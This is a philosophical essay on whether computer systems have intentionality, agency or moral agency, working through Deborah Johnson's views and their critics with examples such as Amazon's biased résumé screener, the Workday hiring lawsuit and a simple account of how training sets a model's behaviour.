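# Intentionality embedded in computer systems: developers' choices, learned behaviour and agency

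## What do intentionality, agency and autonomy mean when said of a computer?

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it will rain is about the weather, and a map is about a region. Agency is the capacity to act, and autonomy is, roughly, the capacity to act without someone else in charge. Philosophers developed these notions mainly for people and, with more hesitation, for animals. Engineers, lawyers and journalists now apply them to computer systems, though not always in the same sense. In 2006 the philosopher Deborah Johnson argued that computer systems have intentionality, which their designers put there, but that they have no mental states and are not moral agents. Many systems now learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote, which makes it harder to tell whose purposes that behaviour reflects.

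Amazon's attempt to automate part of its hiring is a useful example. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that an Amazon team had been building programs to review résumés since 2014, and that the experimental tool gave each applicant one to five stars. According to an excerpt of that report reproduced by the Social Science Research Council, the team trained its models on patterns in the résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of which came from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the system was not rating candidates for software jobs and other technical posts in a gender-neutral way. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool that discriminated*, the team edited the tool to treat terms associated with women as neutral, but Amazon had abandoned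 it by early 2017 because it could not be sure that the tool would not learn another way of discriminating.

As far as has been reported, nobody at Amazon asked for a tool that marked women down, but the low scores were not random either. They may have expressed the developers' purpose, which was perhaps to find more people like those the company already knew. The system may instead have had something like a preference of its own by the end of training. Or the scores may have expressed no purpose at all and only reproduced a pattern in old records.

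### Where a trained system's behaviour comes from

In an ordinary program, a programmer writes the rule, for instance "reject any application for a driving job that lists no licence". For a learned system, the programmer writes a general calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values determine the output. A simple scoring model may have a few thousand parameters, and a large language model many billions. Before training, the parameters usually hold random values, so the output is useless.

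Suppose a firm wants its own résumé screener. Its developers gather training data consisting of old applications, each marked with whether the firm hired the applicant. A training program feeds a batch of these applications to the model, which produces a score for each, and a rule called the loss measures how far the scores are from the recorded outcomes. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this with further batches, perhaps millions of times. Nobody chooses the final parameter values, and usually nobody can tell by looking at them what the model will do with a particular résumé.

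This process could have caused Amazon's problem. If a firm has mostly hired men, a word that appears more often on men's résumés helps predict who got the job. Raising the score for that word lowers the loss, so the adjustments raise it, even if no developer ever thought of the word.

Hyperparameters are settings of the training process, such as the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters (the learning rate) or the number of passes through the data. Developers choose them by hand or leave the search to tuning software. In either case, the training process sets the parameters.

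The imaginary firm used supervised learning, in which every example comes with the answer the model should have given. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply these answers. Instead, the system takes an action and a reward function scores the result. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to high reward more likely. A screener trained this way might choose which applicants to send for interview, gaining a point whenever a manager made an offer and losing a little for every interview that didn't lead to one. Training produces a policy, which is a mapping from what the system observes to what it does.

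In supervised learning, the developers supply an answer for each case that they treat as right. In reinforcement learning, they supply only a measure of success, and the system learns through training how to achieve it. The system's own actions also determine which data it gets. The screener that picks people to interview, for example, gets no evidence about those it turns away. The reward may also come long after the choice that earned it, so the training program has to identify which of many earlier steps led to it. Large language models are commonly trained in both ways. They first learn to predict the next word in a large body of text, where the text itself supplies the answers, and are later rewarded for some replies over others.

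A computer system can behave in ways that nobody asked for without copying old prejudice from its data. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was in wide use, had language models of the GPT-4o generation write counterparts, and then had the same models judge between the versions. When content quality was held constant, most of the models favoured their own version over the human one. In simulated hiring across 24 occupations, applicants who had used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Telling the models to ignore a résumé's origin, or pooling their votes with those of smaller models, reduced this bias by 17% to 63%.

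Xu and colleagues write that the models "prefer" their own work, as nearly anyone would. How much does the verb commit them to?

### Original, derived and as-if intentionality

The philosopher John Searle offers a way to sort such talk in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he compares three sentences about thirst. One is "I am thirsty", said by someone who has drunk nothing all day. If it is true, the speaker really has a feeling that involves a desire to drink. Searle calls the directedness of such a state intrinsic. Other philosophers call it original, meaning that whoever or whatever is in the state has it in their or its own right.

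The second sentence, that "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty" in French, is also literally true. But the words have that meaning only because French speakers use them that way, and they might have meant something else or nothing. Their intentionality is real but derived, like that of a map or a portrait.

Someone who calls a lawn "thirsty" because it has had no water for a week is speaking figuratively. The lawn is merely in a condition in which a person would be thirsty. Searle calls this as-if intentionality, and he includes the thermostat that "perceives" a change in temperature. He insists that as-if intentionality is a way of speaking about things that have no intentionality, rather than a kind of intentionality.

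Searle defends the distinction between real and as-if intentionality by reduction to absurdity. Everything in nature behaves with some regularity, so everything behaves as if it were following a rule or pursuing an aim. A dropped stone, for example, behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth. Anyone who rejects the distinction must therefore count the stone as having a mind. Searle grants that we may not know what to say about some creatures, such as fleas and grasshoppers, but he denies that doubtful cases undermine the distinction.

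In the Amazon case, five stars meant a strong candidate because people at Amazon read them that way, so the rating's meaning is derived, like that of the French sentence. Searle would treat Dastin's statement that the engine "did not like women" as a figure of speech, like calling a lawn thirsty. It is harder to classify whatever pattern among the parameters tied certain words to low scores. No one assigned that pattern a meaning, yet it tracked something about the applicants. Philosophers disagree about whether such a pattern can be about anything in its own right.

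Intention is narrower than intentionality, and the similarity of the words causes much confusion. Bridewell, in a footnote to *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems*, explains that any mental state that is about something has intentionality, whereas to intend is to plan to do something or to do it on purpose. The belief that the bakery shuts at six has intentionality but involves no intention. An intention to go to the bakery this afternoon is a commitment. It stores the result of a decision, so other plans can depend on it. The person can count on sandwiches tomorrow, and friends can ask for a loaf. This view of intention comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. It allows for things that have intentionality but intend nothing, such as a street map.

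### Acting for a reason

Intentions matter here because they are central to the usual philosophical account of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* traces that account to a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson. For example, Larry wants a haircut, believes he can get one from Gus the barber, and goes to Gus's. The desire and the belief together are his reason for going, and on Davidson's view they also cause him to go.

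The causal claim distinguishes the reason a person acted on from other reasons they had. Suppose that Larry would also like a cream soda and knows that Gus sells it. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but he went for the haircut. For Davidson, this means that only the desire for a haircut, with the belief that goes with it, caused the trip. Later writers put an intention between the reason and the movement. A person may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can provide them, and still stay at home until they form an intention to go. In the standard account, then, belief and desire cause an intention, which causes the body to move.

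Belief and desire have to cause an action in the right way, and philosophers have not agreed on what that way is. Davidson himself gave an example of the problem. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His belief and desire have caused the movement they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally. Some philosophers reject the causal account because of such cases, and instead explain action by the agent's goal or by the agent's knowledge of what he is doing.

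An action can also be intentional under one description and not under another. If you flip a switch to turn on the light, you may also alert a burglar you didn't know was there. On Davidson's view, you have done one thing, and you did it intentionally when it is described as turning on the light but not when it is described as alerting the burglar. Amazon's engineers intentionally trained a model on ten years of résumés. The same work can be described as building a tool that marks women down, but there is no sign that they intended it under that description.

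For the account to apply to the tool as well as to its makers, the tool would have to contain something that functions as a belief and something that functions as a desire, and these would have to cause the low score. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have such states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to ascribe them where doing so lets us predict behaviour successfully. Most defenders of the standard account also require internal states that really have the right content. Bridewell gives an example that shows why Dennett's view is appealing. When Lee Sedol played Go against the program AlphaGo, knowing its code could not tell him its next move, so he had to ask what a rational opponent who wanted to win would do.

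### Agents, moral agents and autonomy

In its widest sense, "agent" covers almost anything that has an effect, such as a fire that burns a log. A screening program clearly has this causal agency, since its scores affect who gets an interview. Philosophers more often mean intentional agency, the capacity to act on one's own intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows for a more basic kind of agency between the two, in creatures that may have no mental representations.

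Lawyers use "agent" in another sense, to mean someone who acts on another's behalf. This sense is central to a lawsuit over the hiring software of the American company Workday. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and that every application failed. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of his discrimination claim to go forward on the theory that Workday is an agent of the employers who use its tools. She ruled only that the allegations, if true, would support that part of the claim. Her reasoning depended on how much of the hiring decision the employers had allegedly handed over to Workday. Software that recommends some candidates and rejects others takes part in deciding whom to hire, whereas the maker of a spreadsheet is not an agent just because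 an employer uses it to sort applicants by date of birth and drop everyone over forty.

The agent in that argument is the company, although the order also refers in passing to delegating work to "an automated agent". On the separate question of intention, Lin held that Mobley had not alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. The disparate impact claim survived, and it concerns the effect of a practice and does not require anyone to have intended that effect.

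Workday rejects this account entirely. A spokesperson told ITPro, in *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control. The company argued similarly in filings of 10 November 2026, saying that each customer sets up the platform differently and that employers make their own decisions, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). A hearing on whether the case can proceed as a class action is due in March 2027.

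None of these senses makes something a moral agent, meaning something that can fairly be praised or blamed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of responsibility share. The person must have contributed causally to the outcome and had some control over it, must have been able to know and consider the possible consequences, and must have been free to act without compulsion. A cat stalking a bird is acting in a sense that a fire is not, but nobody thinks the cat is wicked. An argument that a computer system is an agent therefore does not show that it is a moral agent.

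"Autonomy" also has different meanings in engineering and moral philosophy. In engineering, a system is autonomous if it can carry out complex tasks for long periods, in surroundings its makers could not fully predict, without a human directing each step. In moral philosophy, an autonomous person acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically her own and can control what she does. A prisoner may have a great deal of moral autonomy even though guards decide when he eats and sleeps. Only the engineering sense is relevant to one of Mobley's job applications. He applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. The court thought it plausible to infer from emails sent at such hours that the decision was automated, with no person reading his résumé.

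## How can a computer system have intentionality without a mind?

A street map is about a town even though it has no mind. In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson holds that a computer system is directed at the world in a similar way, and that this makes the system morally important.

Johnson classes computers as moral entities, meaning things that matter morally because of what people made them to do. She was trying to get past a debate that seemed to allow only two views. Some writers held that computers are, or could become, moral agents. Johnson agrees with them that computers matter morally, but thinks they are wrong to treat a computer as something that acts independently of people, and that they exaggerate how much computers differ from other technology. Their opponents held that computers can never be moral agents and concluded that morality applies only to the people who use them.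 Johnson agrees that computers are not moral agents, but she rejects that conclusion.

Much depends on what we count as the computer system. Johnson uses "artefact" for a physical object that people have made, and "technology" for that object together with the knowledge, practices and relationships around it. As an artefact, a résumé screener is a program running on some machines; as technology, it also includes the recruiters who read its scores and the firm that decided to rely on them. Johnson regards the artefact as the abstraction, because we have to think of it apart from the setting that gives it a function. She warns that asking whether "the computer" is a moral agent can draw attention away from the people who built it and use it.

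### Five conditions for action

Johnson tests computers against what she takes to be the standard account of action, in a version she had worked out with the philosopher Thomas Powers. Behaviour is open to moral evaluation, on this account, only if five things hold:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other states that are about something. These are mental states, and one of them is an intending to act.
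2. There is an outward, embodied event. The agent moves or does something.
3. The internal state causes the outward event, which is rationally directed at some state of the world.
4. The outward event has an effect outside the agent.
5. The effect falls on a "patient", meaning someone or something that can benefit or suffer harm.

This list requires more than Davidson's account of action does. Someone humming alone in the bath is acting, but the humming affects nobody else, so there is no patient.

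According to Johnson, computers can meet every condition except the one about mental states. A running computer rearranges pixels on a screen, makes sounds and changes the state of other machines. These are embodied events, and the computer's internal states cause them. Some effects are morally neutral, such as a moderate change in the temperature of a room. Others harm someone, as when a signal turns off a life-support machine.

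She considers the objection that it is arbitrary to call some of a computer's states internal, since all of them are physical. She replies that people's brain states are also as physical as their arm movements, and that we draw the line between inside and outside in roughly the same place for people and computers.

Johnson says less about the condition that the behaviour be rationally directed. A person's movement is rationally directed because the person's beliefs and desires make sense of it. If computers have no beliefs or desires, their output must be made rational by something else, presumably the purposes of the people who designed them. Computers would then meet this condition only in a derived way, much as a sentence gets its meaning from people. Johnson could accept that, but it makes her judgement that computers meet four of the five conditions look a little generous.

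### John, Jack and the intending to act

In Johnson's view, computers fail the condition about internal states because they have no mental states. Even if we counted some of their states as mental, none would be an intending to act.

She gives little argument for denying that computers have mental states. We can speak as if a computer's internal states were like a person's, she writes, but this stretches the word "mental", and she expects it to blur the idea of moral agency. She also warns against confusing a model with the thing modelled. Cognitive scientists use computers to represent thinking, including moral thinking, but it does not follow that the computer is thinking. She finds the confusion understandable because computers, unlike most models, also have effects in the world. None of this would persuade someone who believes that minds are themselves computational. On that view, a program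 of the right kind would have beliefs, not merely represent them.

Johnson puts more weight on the intending to act. In her example, two men, John and Jack, have exactly the same beliefs and desires. Both think that a woman called Mary is about to do something reprehensible, want her to stop and see a gun at hand. John picks up the gun, aims it at her and pulls the trigger, while Jack does nothing. Johnson says that John formed an intending to act and Jack did not, and that this difference comes from their freedom, because John chose to shoot. She admits that there is something mysterious about this choice, since nothing determined it in advance, but she thinks that holding people to account makes sense only because they have this kind of freedom.

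This requirement is stronger than the usual idea of an intention. Bratman's description of an intention as a commitment does not require an undetermined choice. A program that settles on a route and then schedules its fuel stops around it has at least something that functions as such a commitment. Johnson would say that the program still lacks an intending to act, because the commitment did not come from freedom.

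The example of John and Jack shows how hard it is to say what this freedom adds. If the two men have the same beliefs and desires, and nothing else about them explains why only John fired, then the difference looks like chance, which is a poor reason to blame him. If something does explain it, such as John being more impulsive, then his intending had causes, as a computer's states do, so having causes cannot disqualify the computer from intending.

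In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon objects that Johnson relies on a disputed theory of free will without defending it. Johnson seems to presuppose libertarianism about free will, the view that people make free choices and could not do so if earlier events determined everything. Many philosophers are instead compatibilists, who hold that a person can act freely in a fully determined world, for example by acting on her own reasons without compulsion. Tollon argues that we would have to settle this dispute about people before we could use Johnson's test on machines. He prefers accounts of autonomy that avoid the dispute, such as those that define it as the ability to govern oneself or to act in line with one's aims.

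Johnson considers the objection that if moral agency needs behaviour that is not determined, some computers may qualify. Defenders of this idea point to neural networks, which learn to behave in ways their programmers do not understand. Such systems might even have something like Kant's noumenal realm, the reality behind appearances in which he located human freedom. Johnson answers that a non-deterministic computer might be free in some sense, but not as people are. She adds, more cautiously, that people and computers have different kinds of bodies, and we have no way of knowing whether their indeterminism is alike in the way that matters morally.

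Johnson could have been tougher on the appeal to neural networks. A neural network that nobody understands may still be entirely deterministic, giving the same output whenever it has the same parameters and input. Many systems include some randomness, as when a language model picks at random among several likely next words, but a random pick is no closer to John's choice than a coin toss is. The appeal therefore gives little support to the claim that computers are moral agents. It also gives little support to Johnson's view, which needs some account of what human freedom is beyond the absence of determining causes.

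### Systems that are poised to behave

Johnson's positive claim starts from the complaint that Descartes and his followers grouped machines with natural objects as things that behave of necessity, and that moral philosophers then left both out of account. Unlike a river, a toaster works as it does because someone decided it should. Johnson quotes Aristotle's remark that a product of craft has its origin in the producer, whereas natural things have their origin in themselves.

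She argues that an artefact's intentionality is connected to its function. An artefact is "poised" to behave in certain ways when it receives certain input. Her main example is a search engine. When she types words into a box and presses a button, the system carries out a series of processes and puts results on her screen. Its designers built it to turn input of one kind into output of another. In that sense the search engine is directed at states of affairs in the world and brings about others.

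Johnson and Powers modelled this on a function in mathematics, which assigns exactly one output to each input. A function can be given by a list, such as a price list that pairs each item with an amount, or by a rule. The rule "double it" covers every number, although nobody has written out all the answers. So Johnson can say that designers put a function into a search engine even though no programmer specified the result for every possible query. Systems that use chance fit the model less neatly, because the same query can produce different results, but they fit if we count the random numbers as part of the input.

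On Johnson's account, a computer's intentionality remains latent until a user provides input. The user has a goal, forms an intending to act and uses the system to carry it out. Johnson acknowledges that much of the input to computers comes from other machines, but points out that people designed those machines and put them in place for their own purposes. Whatever a computer system does therefore involves three kinds of intentionality: the designer's, the system's and the user's. Johnson compares the artefact to a prosthetic because it never acts by itself. The user could not act in this way without the device, which would not exist in this form without its designer.

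Johnson concludes that a computer system always depends on human intentionality, because people made it and set it going, but that it can then carry on without them. This puts computers closer to moral agents than natural objects are, without making them moral agents. It also means that they are not neutral. A falling rock and a bomb may kill the same number of people, but only the bomb is poised to kill, and Johnson counts that as a moral fact about the bomb as well as about those who made and used it.

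### A landmine, and a program that learns

Johnson first considers a very simple artefact, a landmine that soldiers bury during a battle. Many years later, a child playing in the field steps on it, and it explodes and kills the child. The mine can only stay as it is or explode, and it explodes whenever the pressure on it passes a certain level, whatever the source. Johnson calls its intentionality narrow and indiscriminate, and says that it persists through all the years when nobody is thinking about the mine.

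People designed the mine to work without human help, and they designed the mechanism that had to explode once the child's weight was on it. Johnson therefore resists saying that the mine acted autonomously or of necessity, since both descriptions make it sound like a natural hazard. Neither the designers nor the soldiers intended to kill that child, but what they did intend explains why there was a mine in the field and why it exploded under a footstep.

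The example also shows that an artefact's intentionality can go beyond anyone's intentions. The mine was poised to explode under a child even if everyone involved would have been horrified. So when Johnson says that designers put intentionality into an artefact, she must mean all the ways it responds to input, including those the designers never considered.

Her second example is a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm (self-spreading malicious software) in each one it finds, and reports back to the person who launched it. The program also learns by recording which techniques worked on which kinds of machine, so that it does not have to try them all again. After a while, neither the designer nor the user can know exactly how it gets in.

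Johnson argues that a program's complexity or ability to learn does not change its relation to the people behind it. Even when the program learns, she writes, "it learns as it was programmed to learn". In her view, the designer and the user still act together with the program. They cannot foresee the consequences of what they have started, but this shows only that they are taking a risk, and they ought to be careful about doing so.

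The program uses one rule to select its actions, based on the machine it is attacking and its record of what has worked so far. After each attempt, it uses a second rule to update that record with the result. The designer wrote both rules and supplied the initial record. Johnson's remark is plainly true of the second rule, which governs learning. But nobody wrote the record that the program holds after ten thousand attempts, since its contents depend on which machines the program happened to attack.

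Johnson can reply that the learning program is no different in kind from the search engine. If we treat the program's whole history as its input, the designer fixed at the start what it would do after any given history, just as the search engine's designers fixed what it would do with any given query. This seems right as an answer to the suggestion that learning makes the program free, since a program that follows a rule for changing its own behaviour is still following a rule.

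Johnson's triad explains less well where the program's directedness comes from. The worm program learns only better means to an end that its designer chose. Amazon's recruiting tool is a harder case, because its developers do not seem to have wanted it to mark down words associated with women. On the reading that the landmine requires, the tool's readiness to mark those words down was part of its intentionality. But the developers' purposes explain only why the tool learned some pattern from old résumés. Why it learned that particular pattern depends on the résumés, and so on the applicants who wrote them and on earlier hiring. Johnson's triad has no separate place for the applicants or for the people who did that hiring. She counts everyone who contributes to an artefact's design and production as part of its making, so she could include the developers who chose the data, but it would be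 odd to include the applicants.

### The earlier work with Powers

Johnson had once gone further and argued, with Powers, that technological artefacts are moral agents. Brey (2014) describes their argument, from an unpublished 2004 workshop paper, in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*. They held that an agent must cause things and be directed at things, but need not have a mind. A telephone, for instance, is directed at human fingers and ears and at spoken communication. They also compared a speed bump with a pothole. Both make drivers slow down, but a designer meant the speed bump to have that effect, so we can give a reason for what it does as well as a cause. On their view, this made the speed bump an agent, and it was a moral agent because it enforces a moral rule and affects people who can suffer harm. They assigned responsibility for what it does to the people who had put its intentional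 states into it.

This paper already contained the triad, describing the behaviour that results from an artefact as a combination of the designer's intentionality, the user's input and what the artefact does. In 2005 the two philosophers called what a designer, a user and a technology do together "technological moral action". Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, explained that this composite agency was meant to stand beside the older accounts of agency in Aristotle, Kant and Davidson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the same work for the point that the more complex a system is, the harder it becomes to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

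*Computers as Surrogate Agents* (Johnson and Powers, 2009) compares computers with people who act for others. Johnson and Powers set aside whether computers could have intelligence or consciousness like ours. They wanted to show that artefacts have a kind of intentionality regardless, in that artefacts are directed at human capabilities and behaviour. In her 2006 paper, Johnson already refers to the chapter, which was published later.

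Johnson and Powers explain in an abstract that the agent in most discussions of moral agency is someone who pursues their own desires and treats morality as a limit on how they may do so. A stockbroker or lawyer instead pursues a client's interests within the limits of a role, and their own interest lies in filling that role well. A program that someone is using resembles them in some respects. It is directed at the user's interests, depends on information from the user, and operates within constraints. Powers mentions tax-preparation software and search engines as examples.

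They proposed standards of diligence and authority for computer agents, perhaps to be set before the agents are put into operation, just as a client can sue a human broker who is careless or exceeds their authority. They also found the comparison strained in places, since a human agent often has a duty to gather information and keep it up to date, whereas the information available to a program depends on how the program was written and whom it serves. They wondered too whether a program could "know" when to hand over a client's information to a government or a marketing agency.

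The Workday case involves the same sense of "agent", but the court was considering the company, while Johnson and Powers were considering the software. Their position is easy to misread. The published summary of their chapter refers to "the moral agency of computers", but Powers later insisted that neither this chapter nor the 2005 paper had claimed that computers are genuine moral agents. In her own 2006 paper, Johnson avoids the difficulty by calling computers components of human moral agency. On that account, the speed bump would still have intentionality but would not be called an agent.

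### Is this anything more than function?

Johnson's own example of a stick raises the most obvious doubt about her account. She picks up a stick and moves it in a certain way, and it collides with a rock. The stick has received input and produced output, and what it did depended on its shape and composition. She grants that it has functionality in the same sense as an artefact, but says it has no intentionality because no human designed it. Intentionality, in her sense, is therefore functionality plus a history of design.

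Suppose a river wore one stone to a sharp edge, and a toolmaker chipped another into an axe of the same shape, weight and sharpness. They cut equally well, and it may be impossible to tell which is which by examining them. On Johnson's account, only the axe is directed at cutting. Her opponent will say that calling the axe "directed at cutting" adds nothing to saying that someone made it for cutting.

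I think the opponent is right about where the difference lies but wrong to treat it as trivial.

An artefact's history gives us a standard for judging whether it has failed. Powers describes a shovel that does not fit the hand and a sloping pavement that gets in the way of the wheelchair users it was supposed to help. These are bad designs because they do not do what their makers intended. A river-worn stone that cuts badly has not failed, since nobody made it to cut. From the history we can also learn whom to ask for reasons and who could have made the thing differently. Any doubt about whether history matters would apply to every case of derived intentionality, including written language. If spilled ink happened to form the words "j'ai grand soif", the marks would look just like a French sentence but would mean nothing.

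Johnson describes a borderline case in which a tribesman picks up a stick and throws it as a spear. Nobody designed the stick, but she says it has become a technology as well as a natural object, because it now serves a human end. It seems that a user can sometimes provide the purpose that a designer normally provides. She accepts that such cases blur the line between natural and human-made things, but argues that we still need the line, because without it we could not ask what difference human choices have made to the world.

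Tollon draws the line elsewhere, taking Johnson to contrast artefacts that have a task built into them, such as a search engine, with mere tools such as a hammer, which cannot perform or represent a task unless someone is wielding it. That contrast has some appeal, but it does not fit her text, because she attributes intentionality to computer systems "and other artifacts". A hammer is as much a product of human design as a landmine is; the difference is that a landmine can go off when nobody is using it.

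Brey's criticism goes further, although he is answering the 2004 paper. He agrees that a speed bump is directed at cars, and calls this derived intentionality, following Searle. But he denies that the speed bump has intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, that could give it reasons. It is false that a car slowed down because the speed bump intended it to. We can say that slowing cars is the function of speed bumps, or that designers and traffic controllers intend speed bumps to slow cars, without attributing an intention to the speed bump. Brey adds that if we call screwdrivers agents, we lose a useful word for beings that can deliberate and that we can argue with instead of simply moving out of the way.

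Johnson's 2006 paper denies that artefacts have mental states and does not call them agents. The remaining dispute is whether to say that the designer, the user and the computer all contribute intentionality when someone uses a computer, or that only the two people do and the computer contributes a mechanism.

The choice matters when nobody intended the harm. Brey calls anything that helps to bring about a moral outcome a "moral factor". A factor is intentional if someone meant it to contribute in that way and accidental if it merely happened to. Relative to safe driving, a speed bump is an intentional factor and a pothole that slows cars is an accidental one. He says that an artefact is an accidental factor in any good or bad consequences that nobody intended. By this test, the landmine that killed the child is in the same class as the pothole, and so is a recruiting tool that marks women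 down without anyone having meant it to. Brey can still hold people responsible for such artefacts, but Johnson's vocabulary, unlike his, lets us say that people had made the mine poised to do exactly what it did.

### "Can never be"

Johnson concludes that computer systems "are not and can never be (autonomous, independent) moral agents". Her reasons for denying them freedom do not support so strong a claim. If we cannot know whether a machine's indeterminism is like human freedom, we cannot know that a machine is free, or that no machine ever will be. Her denial that computers have mental states does not support the claim either, because she gives no argument that would apply to every computer people might build.

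The words in brackets suggest another reading of the conclusion. At the start of the paper she says that computer systems are not, "alone", moral agents. She argues that computers, however sophisticated they become, will be direct or indirect products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions. If an independent moral agent must act without any such connection to human beings, then no computer could be one, and we know this without knowing anything about freedom or minds.

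This makes the word "never" defensible, but the claim is now much weaker. It rules out computers being moral agents in isolation from people, but not alongside them. Human beings do not act in isolation either. The sociologist Bruno Latour, whose view Brey discusses, says that when he puts on his seat belt, he, the car, its engineers and the police together make him behave morally, but Johnson would not conclude from this that Latour is not a moral agent.

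Powers uses a similar point to defend the possibility that he and Johnson had left aside. By 2013 he thought that computers could in principle be moral agents, which he acknowledges is a departure from their joint work. He now describes the intentionality they had attributed to artefacts as external, like that of a map or a written sentence. He argues that a computer could also have internal intentional states, which would be its own reasons for acting. Some may object that everything in a computer comes from its programmers. Powers replies that parents supply a child's DNA, and much of the child's upbringing consists of instructions from other people, yet the child comes to have beliefs and intentions of its own.

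Johnson's reply is that a child grows up to be free and a computer does not. But that depends on the claim about freedom, on which she has said we cannot compare the two. The human origin of computers cannot settle the matter by itself, because children have a human origin too. Parents do not usually design a child to perform a function for a user, and this difference may be a reason to treat the makers of a computer as more responsible for it than parents are for a grown child. But it does not show that something made for a purpose can never have purposes of its own.

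Powers's positive case is not strong either. He notes that nobody can directly observe another person's reasons. A brain scan would show a person's blood flow but not why they acted, so it would be unfair to demand that we find reasons by inspecting a computer's circuits. He then asks what evidence we could have that a computer's internal states are *not* meaningful to it, and can think of none. But nobody has such evidence about a thermostat either, and this is no reason to credit a thermostat with meanings. Searle's dropped stone illustrates the problem with arguments that would attribute meaning so widely. Powers is more persuasive when he says that if human beings are entirely material, they have no soul that designers would be unable to give a computer. This makes a computer with its own reasons conceivable, but it does not show whether any existing computer has them.

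Johnson also has a practical argument, which may be the best reason for her conclusion. She says it is dangerous to describe computers as independent moral agents because this disconnects what they do from the people who build and deploy them. It also encourages the belief that technology develops by a logic of its own that nobody can alter. When we remember that people made these systems, we are more likely to examine how they made them and to ask for better designs. This argument is about how it would be wise to talk about computers. It would hold even if a future computer turned out to be a moral agent, because its developers would still have made choices worth examining.

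### From intentionality to metaphor

Johnson later changed her vocabulary. In *AI, agency and responsibility*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) hold that artefacts have causal agency but not intentional agency. An alarm clock that rings when it is time to go is causally responsible for alerting someone, but nobody would seriously praise it as they might praise a friend who remembered. They say that computer scientists sometimes attribute intentions to programs, but that intentionality in artefacts is "only metaphorical".

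This seems to directly contradict the 2006 paper, which said that computers have intentionality and treated only their supposed mental states as metaphor. Part of the conflict is over what "intentionality" means. The remark comes in a discussion of whether artefacts have intentions, and the later paper goes on to say that malice and negligence both require intentionality. Here the word seems to mean having intentions, which is narrower than being directed at something. Johnson had already denied in 2006 that computers intend to act, so she has not changed her mind about intentionality in this sense.

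But Johnson has also stopped using the wider sense of intentionality, which is a substantive change. In 2006 the designer, the artefact and the user each had intentionality. In 2018 humans contribute both intentionality and causal efficacy, while the artefact contributes only additional causal efficacy. An alarm clock is therefore no different in itself from a clap of thunder that wakes the same sleeper. Johnson and Verdicchio can still distinguish the two, because someone made the clock to achieve a goal and nobody made the thunder. But the difference now lies entirely in the clock's relation to people, as Brey had wanted.

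The case against moral agency has also changed, and no longer relies on the freedom that separated John from Jack. Johnson and Verdicchio argue instead that intentions are mental and programs are computational, and that these are different kinds of thing. They admit that they have no decisive evidence against computationalism, the theory that something computational could be the same as a human mental state, so they do not say that AI could never have intentions. They add that those who predict such AI have no evidence either. The claim that computer systems "can never be" moral agents has therefore become a claim about who bears the burden of proof.

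Their account of responsibility does not depend on the outcome. In 2006 Johnson said that moral responsibility makes no sense without freedom. In 2018 she and Verdicchio described responsibility as a way to motivate people to behave well, and said it should fall on those who can prevent harm. They keep the three-part structure of designer, artefact and user, which they call triadic agency, and still insist that no artefact brings about its results alone.

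The new vocabulary gives a simpler account of Amazon's recruiting tool: the tool caused the low scores, and only the people at Amazon had intentions. But we can no longer say, as we could in the language of 2006, that the tool itself was poised to mark women down. That was true before it scored its first applicant, and it would have been a fault in the tool even if nobody had ever used it.

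## Which choices shape a system that learns, and what does each one do?

If a recruiting tool is disposed to mark women down before it has scored anyone, that disposition came from how the tool was made. Developers choose the examples a system learns from, the measure of success and the settings of the training process. After training, they or their customers choose how to run it. Most of these choices can be written as a formula or a number, so we can work out what happens when someone changes one. The number sometimes reflects the developers' purposes, sometimes those of the people who produced the data, and sometimes nobody's.

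### The examples

Suppose that the imaginary firm with the résumé screener has records of 100 past applicants who match on every feature the program receives. The firm hired 30 of them and rejected 70. The developers label each hired applicant 1 and each rejected applicant 0. Since the screener cannot tell these people apart, it must give them all the same score, p. A common loss is the squared difference between score and label, which here averages

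0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p².

A score of 0 gives an average loss of 0.30, and a score of 0.5 gives 0.25. The loss is lowest, at 0.21, when the score is 0.30, the average of the labels. Log loss, the other usual choice for yes-or-no outcomes, is also lowest at that score. Training therefore pushes the score towards 0.30 whether or not the firm was right to turn the 70 away.

Now suppose that 50 of the rejections are missing, perhaps because someone deleted old files to save space. In the remaining records, 30 of 50 applicants were hired, so the best score is 0.60. If recruiters interview everyone who scores above 0.5, the deletion gets everyone in the group an interview instead of a rejection. The training program and the firm's opinion of these applicants are the same in both cases.

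The labels reflect the hiring managers' purpose, which was to fill posts rather than to teach a machine. In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues describe the chain of people behind a learned system. They include the people who, often unknowingly, provide training data such as past evaluations of résumés and past criminal sentences. The missing files don't reflect any purpose related to hiring, because whoever deleted them only wanted the space.

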